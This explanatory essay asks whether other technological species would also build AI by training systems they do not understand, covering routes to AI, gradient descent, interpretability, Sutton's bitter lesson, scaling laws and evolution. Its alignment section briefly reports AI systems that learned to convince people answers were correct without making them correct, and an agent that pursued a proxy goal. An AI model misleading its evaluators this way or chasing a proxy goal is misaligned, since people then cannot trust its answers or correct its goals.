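# Would other technological species also build AI by training systems they do not understand?

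## The question and the four routes

Artificial intelligence (AI) means building machines that do work that otherwise takes a mind. Developers made today's most capable AI systems by setting up a program with billions of adjustable numbers and running an automatic procedure that changed those numbers until the program performed well. The resulting systems can write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. Nobody wrote the parts of the systems that produce these abilities or can yet fully explain how they work.

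Humans are the only species anyone has observed developing powerful AI. The question is whether their route is the usual one among technological species, meaning any evolved species, on Earth or elsewhere, that can build computers. Another such species might also train systems it does not understand, as humans have. It might instead work out how minds function and build one deliberately, copy its own brains into computers, or make its own members more intelligent before it gets very far with machines.

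How a species builds AI matters because makers who do not understand a system have trouble checking its goals. Powerful machines with unintended goals are a recurring hazard if most species build AI that way, but a local one if humans are unusual. The astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested, in The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, that AI could stop most civilisations from spreading into space. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes this suggestion as assuming that other civilisations could build AI if humans can. Even if they could, they might build it differently and run into different trouble. The answer also matters for humans, since a species can more easily escape a difficulty that comes from its own choices than one that comes from the nature of computers and minds.

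### Four ways to get there

A route is the way a species first gets minds much more capable than its unaided members. The online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists five routes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. A slightly different division, into four routes, fits this question better. It splits artificial intelligence in two, according to whether the makers understand what they have made. It групps biological improvement with brain-computer interfaces, because both start from living members of the species. It leaves out networks and organisations, because an organisation such as a university can outdo any of its members without containing a single mind that does.

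The human route to AI is to train opaque systems. Search here means an automatic process that tries or adjusts candidate systems and keeps what scores better. A learned system is one whose behaviour came from search over data or trials. For example, to make a program that recognises cows in photographs, its makers collect thousands of photographs, label the ones with cows in them, and let the search adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a cow looks like. A learned system is opaque if its makers cannot explain its workings well enough to predict what it will do in new situations.

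The makers of a designed system wrote its parts and can say what each one does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function there. Every part of a designed mind would be written and understood in this way. A comment in the online discussion *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* puts bridges, planes and old rule-based AI in one class, and trained models, plant cultivars and most drugs in another, based on whether someone can readily answer the question "why does it do that?" Humans have built many designed systems but, so far, no designed mind of general ability.

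Brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. Bostrom described the procedure in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Researchers would preserve the brain by freezing or vitrifying it, cut it into thin slices, and scan the slices with microscopes. Image-recognition software would extract the map of connections, and researchers would combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large enough computer. A good enough copy of a physicist's brain would have the physicist's beliefs, desires and personality. Making one would require extremely good technology but no new theory of how thinking works. Bostrom expected the first copies to be cruder, with distorted but roughly human minds.

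In self-enhancement, a species raises its own intelligence by genetic, medical or electronic means. Parents might, for instance, select embryos for genes associated with high ability, generation after generation, until the typical adult could outthink anyone alive at the start. Bostrom found this perhaps the most attractive path because more competent people would be in charge when machines overtook them. That would also happen sooner, since cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science.

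Real projects can fit more than one of these categories. Daniel Eth (2017), comparing pathways to human-level AI, listed "neuromorphic" systems separately. These borrow the brain's general principles without copying any particular brain, and most of them count here as trained opaque systems. Bostrom had also listed a brute-force path, in which massive hardware partly substitutes for mathematical insight. He called both this path and the neuromorphic one undesirable because either could succeed while its builders only partly understood what they were building. Humans later combined the two, using an enormous amount of computing to train networks loosely modelled on neurons.

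### What training does, with two numbers and with billions

Nearly all of these systems are trained by gradient descent, a search that repeatedly changes a system's numbers slightly in the direction that reduces its error. It is simple enough to do by hand on a small case.

Suppose a traveller has three taxi receipts: 3 coins for 1 kilometre, 5 coins for 2, and 7 coins for 3. The model is

$$\text{fare} = w \times \text{distance} + b$$

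with two adjustable numbers, *w* and *b*, both starting at zero. Its predictions are then all zero, wrong by 3, 5 and 7. Squaring those errors and averaging them gives 27.7, which is the score to bring down.

The next step is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each number rises. Here the score falls by 22.7 per unit of *w* and 10 per unit of *b*, so both should go up, and *w* by more. Moving each by a tenth of its rate gives *w* = 2.27 and *b* = 1.00, and the average squared error drops to 0.33. A second round gives *w* = 2.02 and *b* = 0.89, with an error of about 0.005. Further rounds gradually move *w* towards 2 and *b* towards 1. indepth.dev's *How neural networks learn* uses a line and a few points to teach the same loop of predicting, measuring the error, computing the gradients and updating.

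Anyone can read the finished model, which is 2 coins per kilometre plus 1 for getting in. It is readable because a person chose its form beforehand, and each number in that form has a single meaning.

A neural network has no such form. It consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, and that the training process finds these features without anyone coding them. The arithmetic is the same as for the taxi fares. But nobody has assigned a role to any weight, and a single answer depends on a vast number of weights acting together, so looking at one of them reveals almost nothing. The score also covers only the answers, so if a tangled setting of the weights and a tidy one give equally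 good answers, nothing in the procedure favours the tidy one. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), compared the result to a tomato plant, which a gardener can raise from seed by watering and weeding and still have no idea how it works.

Researchers disagree about how opaque these systems are. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a learned system, has made progress. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire that is labeled a working hypothesis. In the essay's preliminary audits of one open language model, roughly 90% of the neuron responses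 had one main function, and only 2–4% went unexplained.

If that holds up, the parts are far more legible than most researchers had thought. But opacity is about whether we can predict the whole system, and knowing what each part responds to does not yet let us do that. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), replied to Goodfire by returning to the field's original aims, which include anticipating bad behaviour before it appears in use. Meanwhile, two leading teams, at Google DeepMind (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025) and Anthropic (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026), have stopped making full explanation their main goal. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still reported that the makers of such systems do not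 know exactly how the systems think.

### Two ways to miss the intended goal

Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry about misalignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Alignment can fail in two different ways.

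One is the specification problem, the difficulty of stating the intended goal correctly. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is meant to drive safely and comfortably. Nobody knows how to express all of that as a score, so the makers train the car on a substitute score, which it can improve while getting worse at driving safely and comfortably. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but did not make them correct more often.

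The other is the goal-learning problem, also called inner alignment, which is the difficulty of ensuring that a trained system adopts the stated goal and not another that fits the same training. This problem can arise even when the score is right. In another experiment that the safety report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go there" had earned identical scores throughout training, so the scores could not have distinguished between them. The same ambiguity may affect much larger systems. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that a language model's training data fits "do what's genuinely helpful" about as well as it fits "do what makes the human say you're being helpful".

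Opacity makes both problems worse. Makers who could read a system's goals could catch a wrong one before it did harm, but makers of an opaque system have to judge it by its behaviour, which in the coin game was faultless until the coin moved. A designed system can just as easily have a badly stated goal, but it should have much less trouble with the goal-learning problem, since its makers wrote the goal in themselves.

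### How finely to describe the human route

"Would another species do what humans did?" has no single answer until someone says how exactly it must match. Four levels of description, from coarse to fine, will do:

1. Search using cheap computing. A program that generates millions of antenna shapes and keeps whichever scores best in a physics simulation already qualifies.
2. Systems that learn from data. These need not be neural networks; the search could breed ordinary programs and test them on recorded examples.
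3. Neural networks trained by gradient descent, on any material at all, such as images, sensor readings or games.
4. Language models trained on a species' own text and then by trial and reward. In the human version, developers first train a network on a vast body of material, much of it text from the internet, and afterwards reinforce the outputs they like.

An outcome is convergent if most technological species would probably reach it from different starting points, and contingent if it depends on accidents that could easily have gone otherwise. The human route can be convergent at level 1 and contingent at level 4. Level 1 needs little beyond cheap computing and a way to score performance, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued from the history of AI that methods which exploit cheap computing tend to outperform others. Level 4 needs, among other things, an enormous amount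 of computer-readable writing, so a species that wrote little down could have excellent computers but too little text to train a language model.

Whether other species would face the alignment problem depends largely on the level at which it arises. If it comes from search itself, because search keeps whatever scores well regardless of why, then convergence at level 1 is enough to make the hazard general. If it comes from some peculiarity of language models, it tells us little about other species. Even two species that both trained neural networks could get machines with quite different goals. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the same If Anyone Builds It site, argues that evolution, rerun from around the jellyfish stage, would almost certainly not produce human values again.

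### First, eventually, and the sum over routes

In 2014 Bostrom thought that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence, and that nobody knew which would get there first. These two claims are easy to confuse when arguing about other species. With enough time, a species might train systems, copy brains, improve its genes, and finally work out a full theory of minds. But even if it would one day understand minds well enough to design one, it might not wait until then to build AI. The order matters because whichever route succeeds first affects the others. If trained systems arrive before brain emulation, they will probably do much of the work on brain emulation, with whatever goals they happen to have.

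The probability of a bad result for a technological species can then be written as a sum:

$$P(M) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,P(M \mid r)$$

*M* is a misaligned outcome, in which the species ends up with minds far more capable than its own members, and those minds pursue goals their makers did not intend. *r* is the first route, and the sum runs over all four. *P(r)* is the probability that route *r* comes first, counting only species that get such minds, so the four values add up to one. *P(M | r)*, read "the probability of *M* given *r*", is the probability of a misaligned outcome for a species whose first route was *r*.

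A route adds much to the total only if both of its factors are large. Trained systems could be nearly universal and still add little if most species found them easy to align. The route a species takes makes a difference only if *P(M | r)* varies between routes, and there are reasons to expect that it does. Eth compared the safety of three pathways and noted Bostrom's view that the neuromorphic one is the least safe.

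*P(M | r)* also has to include what happens after the first route. The cleverer descendants of a species that enhances itself will probably still build AI, and if that AI is misaligned, the failure counts under self-enhancement. *P(M | r)* also depends on the species as well as the technology, because different kinds of species may take different routes. A species patient enough to wait for a designed mind might also have been careful with a trained one. Its better odds would then be partly due to its temperament, and a hastier species that copied its method should not expect to do as well.

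## Why search with cheap computing overtakes hand-built knowledge

How often training comes first depends on whether trained systems outperform designed ones, and how soon. The best-known argument that they do is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who helped invent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had written down basically the same hypothesis in 2017.

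### Sutton's argument

The essay is short and mostly history, but it contains an argument with four premises:

1. Computing gets steadily cheaper.
2. Built-in human knowledge improves a system early on, then stops helping and can even get in the way.
3. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computing.
4. The contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down.

If computing keeps getting cheaper, a method that keeps improving with it should eventually pass one that has stopped improving. Hand-built methods stop improving because minds are complex and the world always has more detail than researchers have put in. Sutton therefore wanted researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

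He also explained why capable people kept adding knowledge by hand. A research project lasts a few years, and its members tend to treat the available computing as constant. Adding knowledge is then one of the few ways to improve a system, and it works. A little later, much more computing becomes available, but the added knowledge has made the system too complicated to take advantage of it.

Sutton's first example is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture what people understand about the game, and the result dismayed them. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search by using human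 knowledge of the game, and Sutton judged that effort irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. The successful Go programs also learned to estimate the value of a position by playing against themselves. Sutton's other examples are computer vision and speech recognition. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-written knowledge of words and vocal tracts.

Sutton picked these cases, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on the essay, picked others where the lesson fails. Nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators by training neural networks. In factoring large whole numbers, human insight has contributed far more than faster chips have. Nielsen thinks that excluding these cases as not AI amounts to defining AI as whatever hand-written programs do badly. He also reports a narrower version of the lesson from Danilo Rezende of Google DeepMind,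 who thinks it applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This version is easier to defend, and it still covers much of what a general mind has to do, since there are many ordinary skills, such as recognising a cow, that nobody has managed to express.

### Deep Blue was readable

Chess is much stronger evidence that cheap computing overtakes hand-built knowledge than that it produces systems nobody understands. The two claims are easy to confuse because "search" has two meanings. Deep Blue searched through moves. It tried a move, then the possible replies, then the replies to those, and picked the line that came out best. Gradient descent searches through systems by changing the numbers inside them. Sutton calls this "learning", and only learning produces a mechanism that nobody wrote.

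At its peak, Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second on custom chips. It scored positions using about 8,000 features, and Nielsen points out that many came from deep expert knowledge. For example, a rook is worth more on a column with no pawn in its way. Deep Blue's makers let the rook keep about half of that bonus if the pawn blocking it might capture an enemy pawn. This refinement was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

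Cheap computing does not by itself stop a species from understanding its machines. Deep Blue used a huge amount of computing to search 200 million chess positions a second, far more than anyone could follow, and its moves could surprise its makers. But it was a designed system, and they could trace how it rated positions back to rules that someone had written for a reason.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built two decades later, evaluated positions with a trained network instead of hand-made features. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, improved by playing against itself, and soon played better than any human.

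Looking ahead is only useful if a machine can tell good positions from bad ones where the search stops. People wrote down enough of that judgement for chess. They tried for decades to do the same for Go but fell short, and programs eventually learned what was missing. Looking ahead also requires knowing exactly what each move will do, which is easy in board games but rarely possible elsewhere. So a species could use massive computing in systems it still understands, but only for tasks where it can write down both the rules and how to judge a position.

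Nielsen's main complaint about the essay is that "ultimately" gives no date. He guesses, admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, hand-built knowledge was the better choice at the time, and a species that reached general AI at that stage might have done so by designing it.

### How error falls as computing grows

To put a date on the crossing, one needs to know how quickly learned systems improve. The usual summary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

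$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*L* is the loss, the error score that training reduces, and *C* is the amount of computing. $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of computing removes. *A* sets the size of the error above the floor, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly that error shrinks. Each doubling of computing multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the factor is 0.93, so each doubling removes about 7% of the remaining error above the floor. This kind of curve is a power law. The exponents for language models tend to be small, so a very large increase in computing may reduce the loss only modestly. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the same pattern for increases in model size and data.

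Recent experiments mostly agree with the formula over the range they cover. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), standard language models again followed approximate power laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared power laws with exponential curves as the amount of data grew, and the power laws had squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller.

Another result in the same paper is more directly relevant to other species. The paper also describes training neural networks to predict random walks, in which a point hops at random between linked nodes. Power laws fitted the results nearly as well as they did for language, and sometimes better. A random walk contains no grammar or culture, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to human writing.

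The formula may not hold far beyond the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that its exact form may be an artifact of how researchers fit it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the diversity of scaling behaviours a major obstacle to extrapolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local empirical model because its slope differs between experimental settings.

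Companies have also begun to publish figures for how well their largest models learn to predict text during the stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many words, is the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the right next word (or piece of a word) rose from about 37% to about 47%.

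Prediction is still improving, and lately it has been improving faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the cause were a fixed power law and steadily doubling computing, each year's drop should be smaller than the last. Something else must have changed, and better methods are a likely cause. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is less than people tend to assume. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research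 to more efficient use of computing. OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing there instead, which would properly test the power law at this scale.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

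### When the curves cross

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the pace. Suppose a hand-built system gets 20% of cases wrong and never improves. A learned system starts out much worse, at 60%, and follows a power law with no floor:

$$\text{error} = 60\% \times C^{-0.1}$$

where *C* is the amount of computing relative to the start. The two are equal when $C^{0.1} = 3$, so $C = 3^{10}$, or about 59,000. That takes about 16 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the learned system catches up after 32 years.

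| Years | Doublings | Computing relative to the start | Learned system's error | Hand-built system's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 32 | 42% | 20% |
| 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 30% | 20% |
| 30 | 15 | 32,768 | 21% | 20% |
| 32 | 16 | 65,536 | 19.8% | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 15% | 20% |

For three decades, anyone who compared the two systems would have found the hand-built one ahead. After twenty years the learned system has halved its errors and still makes half as many again as its rival. If computing stalls at that point, at 1,024 times the start, the learned system is stuck at 30% and never catches up. The species might quite reasonably conclude that training was a dead end. (If only the price of computing stalls, there is a way out, which is to spend about 58 times as much on a single system.)

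The date depends heavily on the exponent. The crossing comes after 16 years if the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and after 63 years if it is 0.05. Halving the hand-built system's error to 10% would delay the crossing by ten doublings, or twenty years. If 25% of cases were impossible for any learned system to get right, no amount of computing would bring its error down to 20%, and the crossing would never happen.

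Better training methods bring the date forward. A method that gets the same result from half the computing helps as much as one doubling of the hardware. If such methods arrive as often as the hardware doubles, the wait falls from 32 years to 16. Humans seem to have benefited a good deal from such methods.

### Legg's theorem

Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" but did not try to prove it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had proved a related result in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg considered predictors, programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor can learn a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. The complexity of a sequence, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of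 the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

Legg's theorem is that any predictor *p* able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*:

$$K(p) > n - c$$

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or *p*.

The proof takes an arbitrary predictor and builds a binary sequence that defeats it. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous digits, so the predictor is always wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it with a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity cannot be simple.

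Extra computing does not remove this limit, since Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, storage and data. He also showed that some predictors with complexity only slightly above *n* have the required ability, so the bound is nearly exact.

The theorem may support Sutton less than it seems to. It is about learning *every* sequence up to some complexity, including those built to defeat the predictor, while a useful mind only has to learn the sequences its world produces. Some very complex sequences are also easy to learn. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with only zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

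Complexity in this sense means length, and something long can still be easy to understand. A telephone directory is long and hard to compress, but anyone can look up an entry and see what it means. Legg's result rules out a short program that can predict everything up to a high complexity. It doesn't rule out a very long one whose parts people wrote and understood, if enough people were available to write it.

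Legg also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits mathematical analysis of these predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. Roughly, the theorem is that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of proof leaves some true statements unprovable. The makers of a designed mind might therefore understand each part and still be unable to prove how general the whole was.

### Where the human ingenuity goes

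The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people had moved their knowledge to a different part of the system and then stopped counting it. People designed the front end of the best image-labelling networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appeared in the picture. Learning that from examples would have taken many orders of magnitude more computing. People also chose the architecture, collected the training images and wrote the labels.

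Brooks thought some systems needed more built-in knowledge. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. He wrote that no human driver would do that, because people know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white, and they see colours as stable when the light changes. The network was not built with this ability to see colours as stable, and had not learned it from tens of millions of training images.

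Much of this is compatible with Sutton's position as he has since explained it. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need sophisticated algorithms, as long as they improve with more computing. A commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right and expected the best systems always to combine built-in knowledge with brute force. Nielsen reports support for this from physics, where some problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary networks but become workable once researchers build in the known symmetries.

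Brooks's point weakens the claim that computing alone explains progress more than it weakens the claim that progress leads to opaque systems. An engineer who designs an image network to ignore position knows that it will treat a cow in the corner like a cow in the middle, but still does not know which features the network uses to identify a cow. Pachocki similarly says that developers of current AI use many methods, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a great deal of data.

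Brooks also objected to the cost. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and he did not think that was sustainable. Among humans, these companies have so far kept paying, and the systems have kept improving. But Brooks's forecast might hold for a species without such companies, or without investors willing to fund them.

### Whether language models follow the lesson

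Many people in AI cite Sutton's essay to justify large language models, but Sutton is not so sure that it does. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that the models use massive computation and improve with it, up to the limits of the internet, but said that their training text also puts in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. By 2026 he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of it. He also called it a big mistake to use synthetic data, meaning artificial training material, to get past the limits of the internet. One reason, according to his co-founder Khurram Javed, is that people still have to decide which synthetic data is any good.

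Patel replied that learning from experience could start from a model trained on text, because the model already gets some answers right and trial and reward can build on those. Sutton accepted that this was possible in principle. In practice, he said, people who start with human knowledge become attached to it and then lose to people using more scalable methods.

The evidence since then favours Patel, at least for tasks where a computer can check the answer. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is what we would expect if reinforcement learning can add a lot to a model trained on text. Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics, arguing that a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. His objection is therefore still open for robots and anything else that needs long experience of the world.

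This dispute concerns the most specific level of description, language models trained on text, and another species would end up with learned systems whichever side is right. If Sutton is right, a species that wrote very little down would skip an unnecessary step and could train its systems on experience from the start. If Patel is right, that species would lack a valuable head start.

Sutton expects people to understand the intelligent machines they build. He told Patel that humans are moving from copying intelligent beings without understanding them, as parents do when they have children, to designing intelligence whose workings they know. He may be right about the learning method, but people can understand how a system learns without being able to read what it has learned.

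### Mathematics, physics and local economics

Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70. It also need not apply on another planet, and how far it would apply there depends on what each of its premises is based on.

Legg's bound and the arithmetic of the crossing are mathematical, so they hold for any species. An error that follows a power law will eventually fall below any fixed level above its floor. But nobody has proved that learning must follow a power law. The random-walk experiments suggest that the pattern comes from prediction problems in general, so the premise that learning keeps improving with computing probably holds fairly well for other species.

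Physics partly determines how cheap computing can get. Brooks reported in 2019 that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. At twenty years per doubling, the crossing in the invented example would take about 320 years. Nielsen guessed that computing per unit of cost might still improve a million times or more over a few decades. That is about 20 doublings, and the example needs only about 16. Whichever of them is closer, physics clearly permits much more efficient computing. Brooks compared a self-driving car, which needs about 2,500 watts for computing, with a human brain, which runs on 20.

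How fast a species gets there, and how much it spends, depends on its economic conditions. Human AI benefited from graphics chips that people had bought to play games. Training runs have also grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that this accounts for about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and Epoch expects the largest ones to reach that limit around 2027. A contributor to the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thinks there will probably be too little training text for the computing available in 2028 to 2030.

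The plateau in hand-built knowledge is the premise most specific to humans. It depends on how many experts a species has, how long they live, how well they can put what they know into words, and what they cost compared with chips. Sutton explains why researchers keep building in knowledge partly through human psychology, including the personal satisfaction they get from it. A species with plentiful experts and expensive chips could keep getting better results from hand-built knowledge than from search for centuries, which would give it time to work out how to design a mind.

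## What biological evolution shows about finding minds by search

Even a species that would rather rely on its experts than on computing power has at least one example of search producing a mind, namely itself. Natural selection keeps variations that leave more descendants, and nothing in the process understands why they help. Every technological species probably traces back to this process. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even if earlier aliens designed some alien intelligence, the chain of designers would almost certainly lead back to natural selection, the only known natural process that produces complex working parts. Humans still cannot explain their own brains, which this process produced, well enough to build one.

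Evolution produced minds by search, but whether this means that finding them is fairly easy depends on how much searching evolution did and how much luck was involved.

### Two arguments from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued from human evolution that engineers could probably build human-level AI within this century. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that this reasoning runs together. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

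1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

"Not hard" means here that most planets with life would also get human-level intelligence.

The third premise has some intuitive support. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that were relatively easy for people but not for evolution. People can plan and use theory, so a problem should be no harder for them than it was for evolution. But the two authors also note that the premise needs evidence from outside evolution about how good engineers are. Someone with enough confidence in engineers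 would not need the evolutionary argument.

The other argument, from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with the claim that engineers will soon be able to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as went into human intelligence. They would use genetic algorithms, programs that score a population of candidates and copy the best ones with random changes. On this argument, those programs should then produce human-level intelligence too.

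The argument from problem difficulty supports designing a mind as much as training one, because it doesn't depend on the method used. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms is about search, and anyone can check its extra premise with arithmetic.

### What a replay would cost

Shulman and Bostrom left out most of the history of life because engineers have electricity and do not need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They considered only the evolution of nervous systems, which took less than a billion years. They counted neurons because a computer has to run a candidate brain to score it.

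The world has about $10^{19}$ insects. Giving each one the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly makes $10^{24}$, and another factor of ten covers all other animals. (Humans hardly matter to the count. Before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under $10^{18}$ neurons in all.) Fitting a billion years into one year means running these $10^{25}$ neurons a billion times faster than life:

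$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times (\text{operations per neuron per second})$$

A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations to simulate one second of its activity. Very detailed models need up to about $10^{10}$, and models that lump neurons together might need only one. Shulman and Bostrom put the total at $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second. The top of that range matches their inputs ($10^{34} \times 10^{10}$), but the bottom seems to be a thousand times too low, since $10^{34} \times 1$ is $10^{34}$, not $10^{31}$.

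A year has about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the whole replay would take $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations. The largest training run with a public estimate in 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates to put it at almost $10^{27}$ operations, over 50 million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018. Epoch AI's summary page lists an earlier record of about $5 \times 10^{26}$, for Grok 4.

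| | Total operations | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | about $2 \times 10^{19}$ | a 50-millionth |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost $10^{27}$ | 1 |
| Replay, published low end | $3 \times 10^{38}$ | 300 billion times |
| Replay, low end recalculated | $3 \times 10^{41}$ | 300 trillion times |
| Replay, high end | $3 \times 10^{51}$ | $3 \times 10^{24}$ times |

In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed $10^{16}$ operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century of growth at that rate would bring the supercomputer figure to about $10^{31}$, which just about reaches the low end of the published estimates. Shulman and Bostrom therefore doubted that the argument from evolutionary algorithms could succeed.

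Shulman and Bostrom did expect an engineered search to need much less computation than simulating natural evolution. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Bigger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so greater intelligence often gave no overall reproductive advantage. An engineer could select for reasoning directly, in a simple artificial world that takes little computation to run. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such improvements would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If intelligence needed a physically realistic world to evolve in, simulating that world would increase the computation instead.

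### Why nobody had to pay it

Nobody has replayed evolution. Humans got capable AI with at least eleven zeros still missing, mainly because of two shortcuts.

One difference is the gradient. In a genetic algorithm, each trial produces one score for the whole candidate, and the next change is a guess. An animal's death likewise doesn't show which of its genes should have been different. Gradient descent calculates a slope for every number in the system at once, and each slope shows which way to adjust that number. The taxi example had only two numbers, which anyone could have found by trial and error, but a large network may have a trillion.

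The saving grows with the number of adjustable numbers, *N*. Imagine the score as a landscape with *N* dimensions, in which the steepest way down has slope *g*. A random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one, and its squared slope is on average only

$$\frac{g^2}{N}$$

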